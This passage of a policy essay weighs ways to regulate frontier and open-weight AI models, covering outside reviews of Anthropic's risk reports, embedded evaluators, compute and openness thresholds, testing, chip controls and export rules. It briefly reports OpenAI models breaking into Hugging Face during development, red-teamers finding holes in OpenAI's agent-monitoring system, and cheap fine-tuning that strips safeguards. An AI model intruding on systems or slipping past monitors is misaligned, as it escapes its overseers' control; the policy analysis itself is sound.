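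Compute thresholds automatically exempt smaller developers, which CSET describes as an attraction because it protects competition. But the exemption also covers a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply.

Whether a developer is covered also depends on the choice of financial threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover a start-up that spends $2 billion a year on training and earns $50 million, but California and New York would not class it as a large frontier developer. A revenue test also tends to favour companies that give their models away, because they may earn less from them. The state laws do not exempt open weights, but their revenue thresholds could have some of that effect.

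*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that officials could identify leading developers when progress came mainly from larger training runs, because those runs needed scarce chips and energy. If more progress comes from other methods, a company may become dangerous before it is large enough for officials to notice. The Center for Data Innovation objects that SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment of its definitions and wants Congress to commission a definition based on capabilities.

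Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that developer rules would be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this. They favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, because strict controls on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, and GLM-5.3 has already turned security fixes into working exploits, so the concession applies to much of the current problem.

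### Outside reviews of Anthropic

A rule that places duties on developers needs someone to check whether they do what they promise. The closest existing examples of such checks are voluntary. Several involve METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviews the reports in which Anthropic assesses its own risks.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

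In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

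They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This counts against the idea that a company's practices are the best thing to regulate. A regulator who had approved Anthropic based on this review would have needed to reassess the company as soon as it trained a more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it but did neither, and their conclusions did not change during its checks before publication.

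### Assessors inside the companies

On October 15, Anthropic announced much wider access for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
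|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| Four groups at OpenAI | A scope agreed with each group | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture as evaluators and mentions early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

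Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what an assessor can find inside a company. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so long before the point when outsiders usually test a finished model. An assessor present during development can also check whether the company's monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to warning signs.

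METR did something similar at OpenAI in October. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities that no test of a model's answers would have revealed.

Giving outside assessors more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but readers could not check much of the reasoning.

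In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A regulator with the legal right to see the private evidence could have investigated the disagreement about the threshold.

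*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that METR lacked the staff, independence and authority to act as a check on Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

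The criticism about authority is the hardest to answer. METR has shown it will criticise Anthropic in public, but it cannot make the company hand over documents or act on its findings. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

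State law does not fill this gap, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires outside assessors. Lawfare describes a stronger arrangement that is already under consideration in the federal government. An industry body would write legally binding rules for every frontier developer. A government agency would supervise the body, and companies could appeal to that agency and then to federal court. Industry might still gain too much influence over the body, but a company could not avoid its rules by ending a contract.

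### Publishers in other countries

All these arrangements work best when the developer has something to lose in the place that regulates it. A foreign company that sells a closed model usually has local customers, and a government can threaten that business. One that publishes weights may have no office, staff or sales there, yet anyone with an internet connection can use its model.

New York would struggle to enforce the RAISE Act against such a company. The Act covers frontier models developed or operated in the state, and a court might have to decide whether it applies to the original developer when someone else runs a downloaded copy there. Even if it does, the attorney general would need to establish how much compute and revenue the company had, then collect a fine from a business with no assets in the country, while the model remained available.

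The state would have many local users of the model to regulate, but none of them would have the developer's duties. A US cloud provider that hosts a Chinese model did not train it, so it isn't the model's frontier developer. A start-up that fine-tunes the model with a small amount of compute probably isn't either.

Inspection by embedded assessors is even less likely, because it requires the company's consent. A Chinese developer may refuse to give Americans access to confidential work, or its own country's rules may forbid it. Foreign developers can adopt their own safety policies, as DeepSeek and Z.AI have, but an American regulator cannot enforce them.

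The EU has a slightly better tool because it requires foreign providers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative whom officials can contact, though a company with no European business could ignore the requirement. Any government can still test the published weights without the developer's help. It can also regulate local companies that host the model or buy it for public use, but it would then have to decide which models those companies may use, which a rule about developers doesn't settle.

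## Which rule makes which mistakes

A government could use openness, training compute, developer or test results to decide which models a company may host or which need a review before release. Any of these rules will miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless ones. Each also costs money to run and gives developers a reason to change what they do. For the table, we assume that a rule adds duties for the models it covers.

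| Basis of the rule | Dangerous models it misses | Harmless models it burdens | Cost of running it | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Closed models with poor safeguards | Open models with little ability to do harm | Almost nothing | Keeping weights private |
| Training compute | Small models with dangerous skills | Large models without them | Low, if developers report honestly | Getting the same ability from less compute |
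| Developer | Models from companies too small to qualify | Minor products of large companies | Low for disclosure, high for inspection | Staying below the revenue or spending limit |
| Testing | Models that fail only under attacks nobody tried | Sound models that the judge misreads | High, mostly for skilled staff | Training to the test |

Whether an incentive is useful depends on which harm the regulator wants to prevent. Developers can avoid a rule based on openness by keeping a model's weights private, which stops outsiders from retraining the model but makes it no harder to jailbreak. A rule based on testing gives developers a reason to improve the model's safeguards, at least against the kinds of attack the testers use.

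### An invented example

Suppose a regulator oversees 50 open-weight and 50 closed models, some weak and the rest sound. Flagging a weak model triggers extra duties that prevent the harm it would have caused. The loss is 10 for each weak model missed and 1 for each sound model flagged. A test catches 85% of weak models and clears 90% of sound ones, and the testers' fees are added to these losses.

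First, let "weak" mean that a model gives harmful help when someone prompts it cleverly, and suppose this is true of 30 open models and 20 closed ones. Flagging every open model misses the 20 weak closed models and burdens 20 sound open ones:

20 × 10 + 20 × 1 = 220

Testing all 100 models misses 7.5 of the 50 weak ones on average and flags 5 of the 50 sound ones:

7.5 × 10 + 5 × 1 = 80, plus fees

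Testing is the better rule unless the fees come to more than 140, or 1.4 per model.

Now let "weak" mean that someone can remove the model's safeguards by any means, including further training. This is true of 48 open models and 5 closed ones, perhaps because those five have permissive fine-tuning services. The costs of the two rules become:

Flagging open models: 5 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 52

Testing: 7.95 × 10 + 4.7 × 1 ≈ 84, plus fees

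If the regulator has the same 100 models and the same test, but wants to prevent the removal of safeguards instead of weakness under prompts, flagging open models is cheaper than testing, even if the tests are free. Improving the test would not easily change this result. To beat the openness rule, a free test would have to catch about 91% of weak models, compared with 57% for weakness under prompts.

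The regulator has other options too. It could flag the open models and test only the closed ones, or flag everything.

| Rule | Weak under prompts | Removable safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every open model | 220 | 52 |
| Test every model | 80 + fees | 84 + fees |
| Flag open models, test closed ones | 53 + fees for 50 tests | 14 + fees for 50 tests |
| Flag every model | 50 | 47 |

Flagging every model does surprisingly well because a needless burden carries only a tenth of the penalty for a miss. That is realistic for a light duty such as registration, which might as well apply to everyone, but a long delay before release is a heavier burden. If the penalty for a needless burden is 5, flagging every model has a total penalty of 250 in the first case and 235 in the second. The totals are about 100 in both cases for testing, 300 and 60 for flagging open models, and 145 and 40, plus fees,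 for flagging open models and testing closed ones.

The example also leaves out capability. Removing a model's safeguards does little harm if the model can't do anything dangerous, so openness is a poor guide to the harm even though it is a very good guide to whether people can remove the safeguards. Suppose only 10 of the 48 open models with removable safeguards, and all 5 of the closed ones, could do serious damage. At the original costs, flagging every open model would miss 5 dangerous models and burden 40 harmless ones, for a total of 90. A test that measured capability as well as safeguards, with the same accuracy as before, would cost about 31 plus fees.

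### Reasons to use a proxy

Proxies cost little to check, and they let developers know in advance how a rule will apply to them. A company planning a training run can estimate how many operations it will take, and it knows whether it intends to publish the weights. Under a testing rule, the company finds out how the rule applies only after it has paid for the training.

The US review framework lacks that certainty. Conner lists as open questions which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. With a published threshold, even a crude one, companies would at least have known whether to expect a review.

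Proxies are also hard to dispute. A company that fails a test can argue about the prompts, the settings and the judge. It has less to argue about if the rule depends on compute, even though compute estimates can be quite inaccurate. Officials can also check compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites earlier research describing it as detectable and quantifiable, with a very concentrated supply chain.

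Proxies and tests can be combined by using compute as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues accept. This saves testing fees, but either stage can miss a weak model. If the filter sends 90% of weak models to the test and the test catches 85% of those, together they catch 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5%. The filter should therefore err towards sending models to the test, particularly when a miss does much more harm than an unnecessary test.

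### Ageing and gaming

A compute threshold goes out of date as developers learn to reach the same level of ability with less compute. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), progress increasingly comes from better algorithms, better model design and more efficient ways of running models. If these improvements halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^24 in three years. A threshold fixed at 10^25 would then miss new models as dangerous as the ones it was meant to cover.

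The threshold could also cover more models that are no longer near the frontier, as more companies can afford large training runs. Lowering it would cover the efficient models, but also even more models that are not near the frontier.

The cost of running models has fallen even faster. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of using a GPT-3.5-level model dropped more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. More people can therefore afford to use a dangerous model below the threshold.

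The definition of an open-weight model stays the same from year to year, but the models that meet it become more capable. An exemption for open-weight models that did little harm in 2024 could do much more when such models can turn security fixes into working exploits. A legislator who regulates by openness should therefore expect to revisit the duties attached to it.

Gaming is hardest to prevent when the dangerous change is cheap. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning a model through OpenAI's service on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, compromised its safeguards. A compute threshold low enough to cover that fine-tuning would also cover almost everyone who customises a model for ordinary work.

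A definition of openness can also leave gaps. If a rule applies only to weights that anyone can download, a developer could avoid it by requiring users to fill in a form and then approving everyone. To catch this, an official would have to check how the developer handles the forms, which would make the category less simple to apply.

### Tests for capable models of either kind

Much of the recent argument about mixed rules began in July 2026, when the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. *Responsibility follows control* reports that more than 230 companies and organisations have signed an industry letter defending open weights. In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) posted, they argue that open weights make AI more widely available and give Americans more control over technology they rely on. Masnick (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed a few days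 late and Anthropic did not.

Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight models. Amodei denied this. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Masnick was unconvinced and accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good.

Whether that is fair depends on the test. Requiring safeguards to survive hostile training would in effect be a ban, while a test of added danger would let many models through. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in which test is used. A law that postponed setting the pass mark would leave most of this dispute unresolved.

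An article in Tech Policy Press agrees with the signatories that banning open models is a terrible idea, but disagrees that this justifies exempting them from requirements to reduce risk. That seems right. Under a rule without that exemption, a model's capability determines whether it needs testing, and its openness determines how it is tested, since only an open-weight model needs to be tested against an attacker who has the weights.

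### Graded release

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers release a model only as openly as they can show is safe. Most models could still be published in full. If a frontier model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, its developer could restrict downloads to vetted researchers, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment without access to the weights. If no form of open release was safe enough, the model would stay closed.

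The proposal responds to inconsistent decisions by companies. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher on a general index of ability. They acknowledge that the index did not measure the risks that worried Anthropic, so the comparison is better evidence of a lack of common standards than of danger from R1.

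Under this rule, developers who intend to publish a model's weights must demonstrate safety, and the result determines how much they can release. Another rule would need to cover closed models that are easy to jailbreak. Özcan and colleagues worry about the opposite gap, in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny and equally capable open models face very little.

The main practical objection is that vetting doesn't keep weights under control for long if even one recipient leaks them. A sandbox is safer, but it allows less research. Both also need staff and money to maintain. The Centre for Future Generations, where the three work, concedes that restricted access for AI would need careful new design and take time to set up.

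Özcan and colleagues also hope for better technical safeguards, including the tamper-resistance method TAR, but say these are still at an early stage. TAR's poor results in *TamperBench* support that caution. Until such methods improve, the top tier will mostly contain models that are safe to publish because they can't do much harm. Some future models might never qualify, which would leave most of the world without direct access to them.

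### Open releases in exchange for a safe harbour

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute in October 2026, proposes having some companies promise to release open weights, rather than restricting their release. Leading American developers want an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats without being accused of collusion. In exchange for this protection, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passed an independent risk evaluation.

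The proposal is meant to reduce reliance on Chinese models. American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so people who build products can't plan around them. Regular releases would also lower prices, because any company with servers can host a published model and compete for customers.

Under this arrangement, a company's claim to the safe harbour determines who has to publish, and the evaluation determines when a model is safe enough to release. The schedule may put pressure on evaluators to pass a model, because if it fails, its developer is late and the public loses an American alternative to a Chinese model. Evaluators would need enough independence to fail a model repeatedly.

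The delay between the closed and open versions is just as difficult to set. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that leading open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in cyber capability. If American companies wait a year to release the open version, developers could already have a better Chinese model, but if they wait only three months, the evaluators will be deciding whether to release a model close to the frontier.

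A company could also satisfy the schedule with a model that is safe mainly because it isn't very useful, unless the agreement defines "capable". The arrangement might produce some good open-weight models, but it would not replace a rule for dangerous ones, because a company that didn't want the safe harbour could ignore it.

### Controls in the chips

Gomes argues that restrictions on weights push people towards less visible ways of getting AI, and that governments should build controls into the hardware that trains and runs models. One design, FlexHEG, adds a tamper-proof enclosure and a small processor to an AI chip. The processor could confirm, without revealing the data or the model, that a training run stayed under a compute limit.

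Gomes suggests three initial rules:

1. Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set amount of compute.
2. The most capable models run only as approved copies on verified hardware.
3. Chips check in with an authority at regular intervals, and lose some of their capability if they don't.

Compute determines which models these rules cover, and openness plays almost no part. Gomes sees openness as a fact about how a model is distributed, which is weak evidence of whether anyone can supervise its use.

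The first rule would miss the tampering that Gomes worries about most. Removing a model's refusals takes very little compute, so it would not appear in a record of large training runs. Limiting all computation on unverified chips might catch it, but would also interfere with a lot of harmless work.

The second rule is hard to reconcile with open weights. If people can run only approved copies of a model, they can't freely download and use it, even if the file is public. This rule clearly restricts how the most capable models are deployed, although Gomes writes that none of the three rules do so.

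The technology is also incomplete. Most secure computing environments run on ordinary processors, and in one comparison that Gomes cites, AI chips were about 12 times as fast on average. Gomes accepts that chips without the new controls would remain in use for years, and compares the transition to the phasing out of leaded petrol, when new products had to meet a stricter standard while old ones stayed in use. The comparison is weaker if the most dangerous AI users deliberately keep the old chips.

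A more serious objection is that governments could use the controls to watch legitimate research, damage competitors or cut off political opponents. Even friendly countries may not want chips that someone abroad can switch off. Gomes would require several parties to approve any restriction, record every use in a log that outsiders can audit, and make the powers expire unless legislators renew them. These protections are sensible, but countries would have to agree on who can approve restrictions, so a national testing law could start much sooner.

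### Bans and export controls

A ban on Chinese open-weight models would use the developer's country as its proxy. The House Homeland Security Committee found that these models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The chairmen compared the situation to cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012.

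The comparison is only partly convincing. A company can run a downloaded model on its own computers without any connection to the developer, although the model could still contain a backdoor. A ban on Chinese models would also cover those that pass every test and miss American models that are easy to misuse. If an American company fine-tuned a Chinese model and renamed it, officials would have to decide which country it came from.

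Brookings argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares them to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says have raised prices. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether a government could implement a ban on open-weight models at all.

Gomes offers two pieces of evidence that people get around restrictions. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of AI chips, and 69% of organisations in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither measures how often people would evade a government restriction on weights, but copying weights is easier than smuggling chips, so evasion would probably be at least as common.

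Export controls have a similar problem once a model is public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them on Anthropic, a closed developer, telling it that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

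The order was far too broad for its purpose, but it took effect immediately. The same order to an open-weight developer could have stopped new downloads from the developer's own site, but every existing copy would have kept running. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The clearest one is the developer, before it publishes the weights.

Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. It prefers assessing models one by one. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that don't achieve their aims and paying more attention to the firms that provide access to models. Focusing on those firms is a reasonable way to deal with misuse of hosted models,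 but regulators would still need another rule to decide which weights are too dangerous to publish.

### Free speech

In the United States, a rule that stops a developer from publishing weights may conflict with the First Amendment, particularly if weights count as speech. Courts are especially wary of prior restraints, which block speech before it is published.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly work as instructions for a machine. Another Lawfare article argues instead that language models have a clear claim to strict scrutiny, the most demanding test US courts apply to restrictions on speech, because they are models of expressive activity. The article accepts that governments can regulate AI systems, but urges lawmakers to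 be careful about which part they regulate.

Under the First Amendment, the purpose of a restriction may matter more than what weights are. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law could restrict the transmission of weights because they enable dangerous capabilities, since courts have upheld similar restrictions even on source code. This favours a rule based on measured capability. A rule that restricted every open-weight model would be harder to defend on that ground, because it would also cover models that can't do much harm.

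Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the legal status of weights unclear but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. That would mean giving developers clear standards, a prompt decision and a way to challenge a refusal in court, where the government would have to justify it. A secret pass mark or a review with no deadline would be difficult to defend. These protections would make testing slower to set up and more expensive, but would also give developers some of the certainty that makes proxies attractive.

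A closed service could go through the same test with less legal risk to the government, because an order to improve a filter doesn't stop anyone from publishing weights. So openness may affect the procedure as well as the test, even if capability determines which models are covered.

### Sovereignty

Restrictions also affect countries that have no say in them. In October 2026, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* discussed what restrictions mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without depending on foreign companies or governments. Few countries can train a leading model themselves. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI.

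Many governments rely on open weights. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed projects outside the United States and China, including 50 that are developing language models. Of the 40 that disclose how they build them, 19 start from an existing open-weight model, 17 train from scratch and 4 do both, so 23 of the 40 would be affected if developers stopped publishing suitable models.

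A hosted American model is a risky substitute. The June export order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers without warning, whereas a government that had downloaded a model could have kept using it. But open weights provide only partial independence, because a foreign developer still decides whether to publish the next version. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack" of open-source models and varied hardware for countries that want to avoid depending on the US or China. Such a stack would work only if those countries agreed on standards and combined their purchasing power.

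The Centre for Future Generations argues that countries that want the sovereignty benefits of open models must also invest in safety infrastructure. A health ministry that fine-tunes a model for a local language could accidentally weaken the model's safeguards, and would need someone who can detect the change.

Most national projects probably don't need the few models with the most dangerous capabilities, so a rule that restricts only those models would hinder them much less than one that covers all open weights. Under graded release, someone would still have to vet foreign researchers. If only American officials could approve them, a university in Brazil or Kenya would need those officials' permission to study a restricted model. For the chip controls, Gomes suggests regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur. Similar authorities could vet researchers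 who want access to restricted weights.
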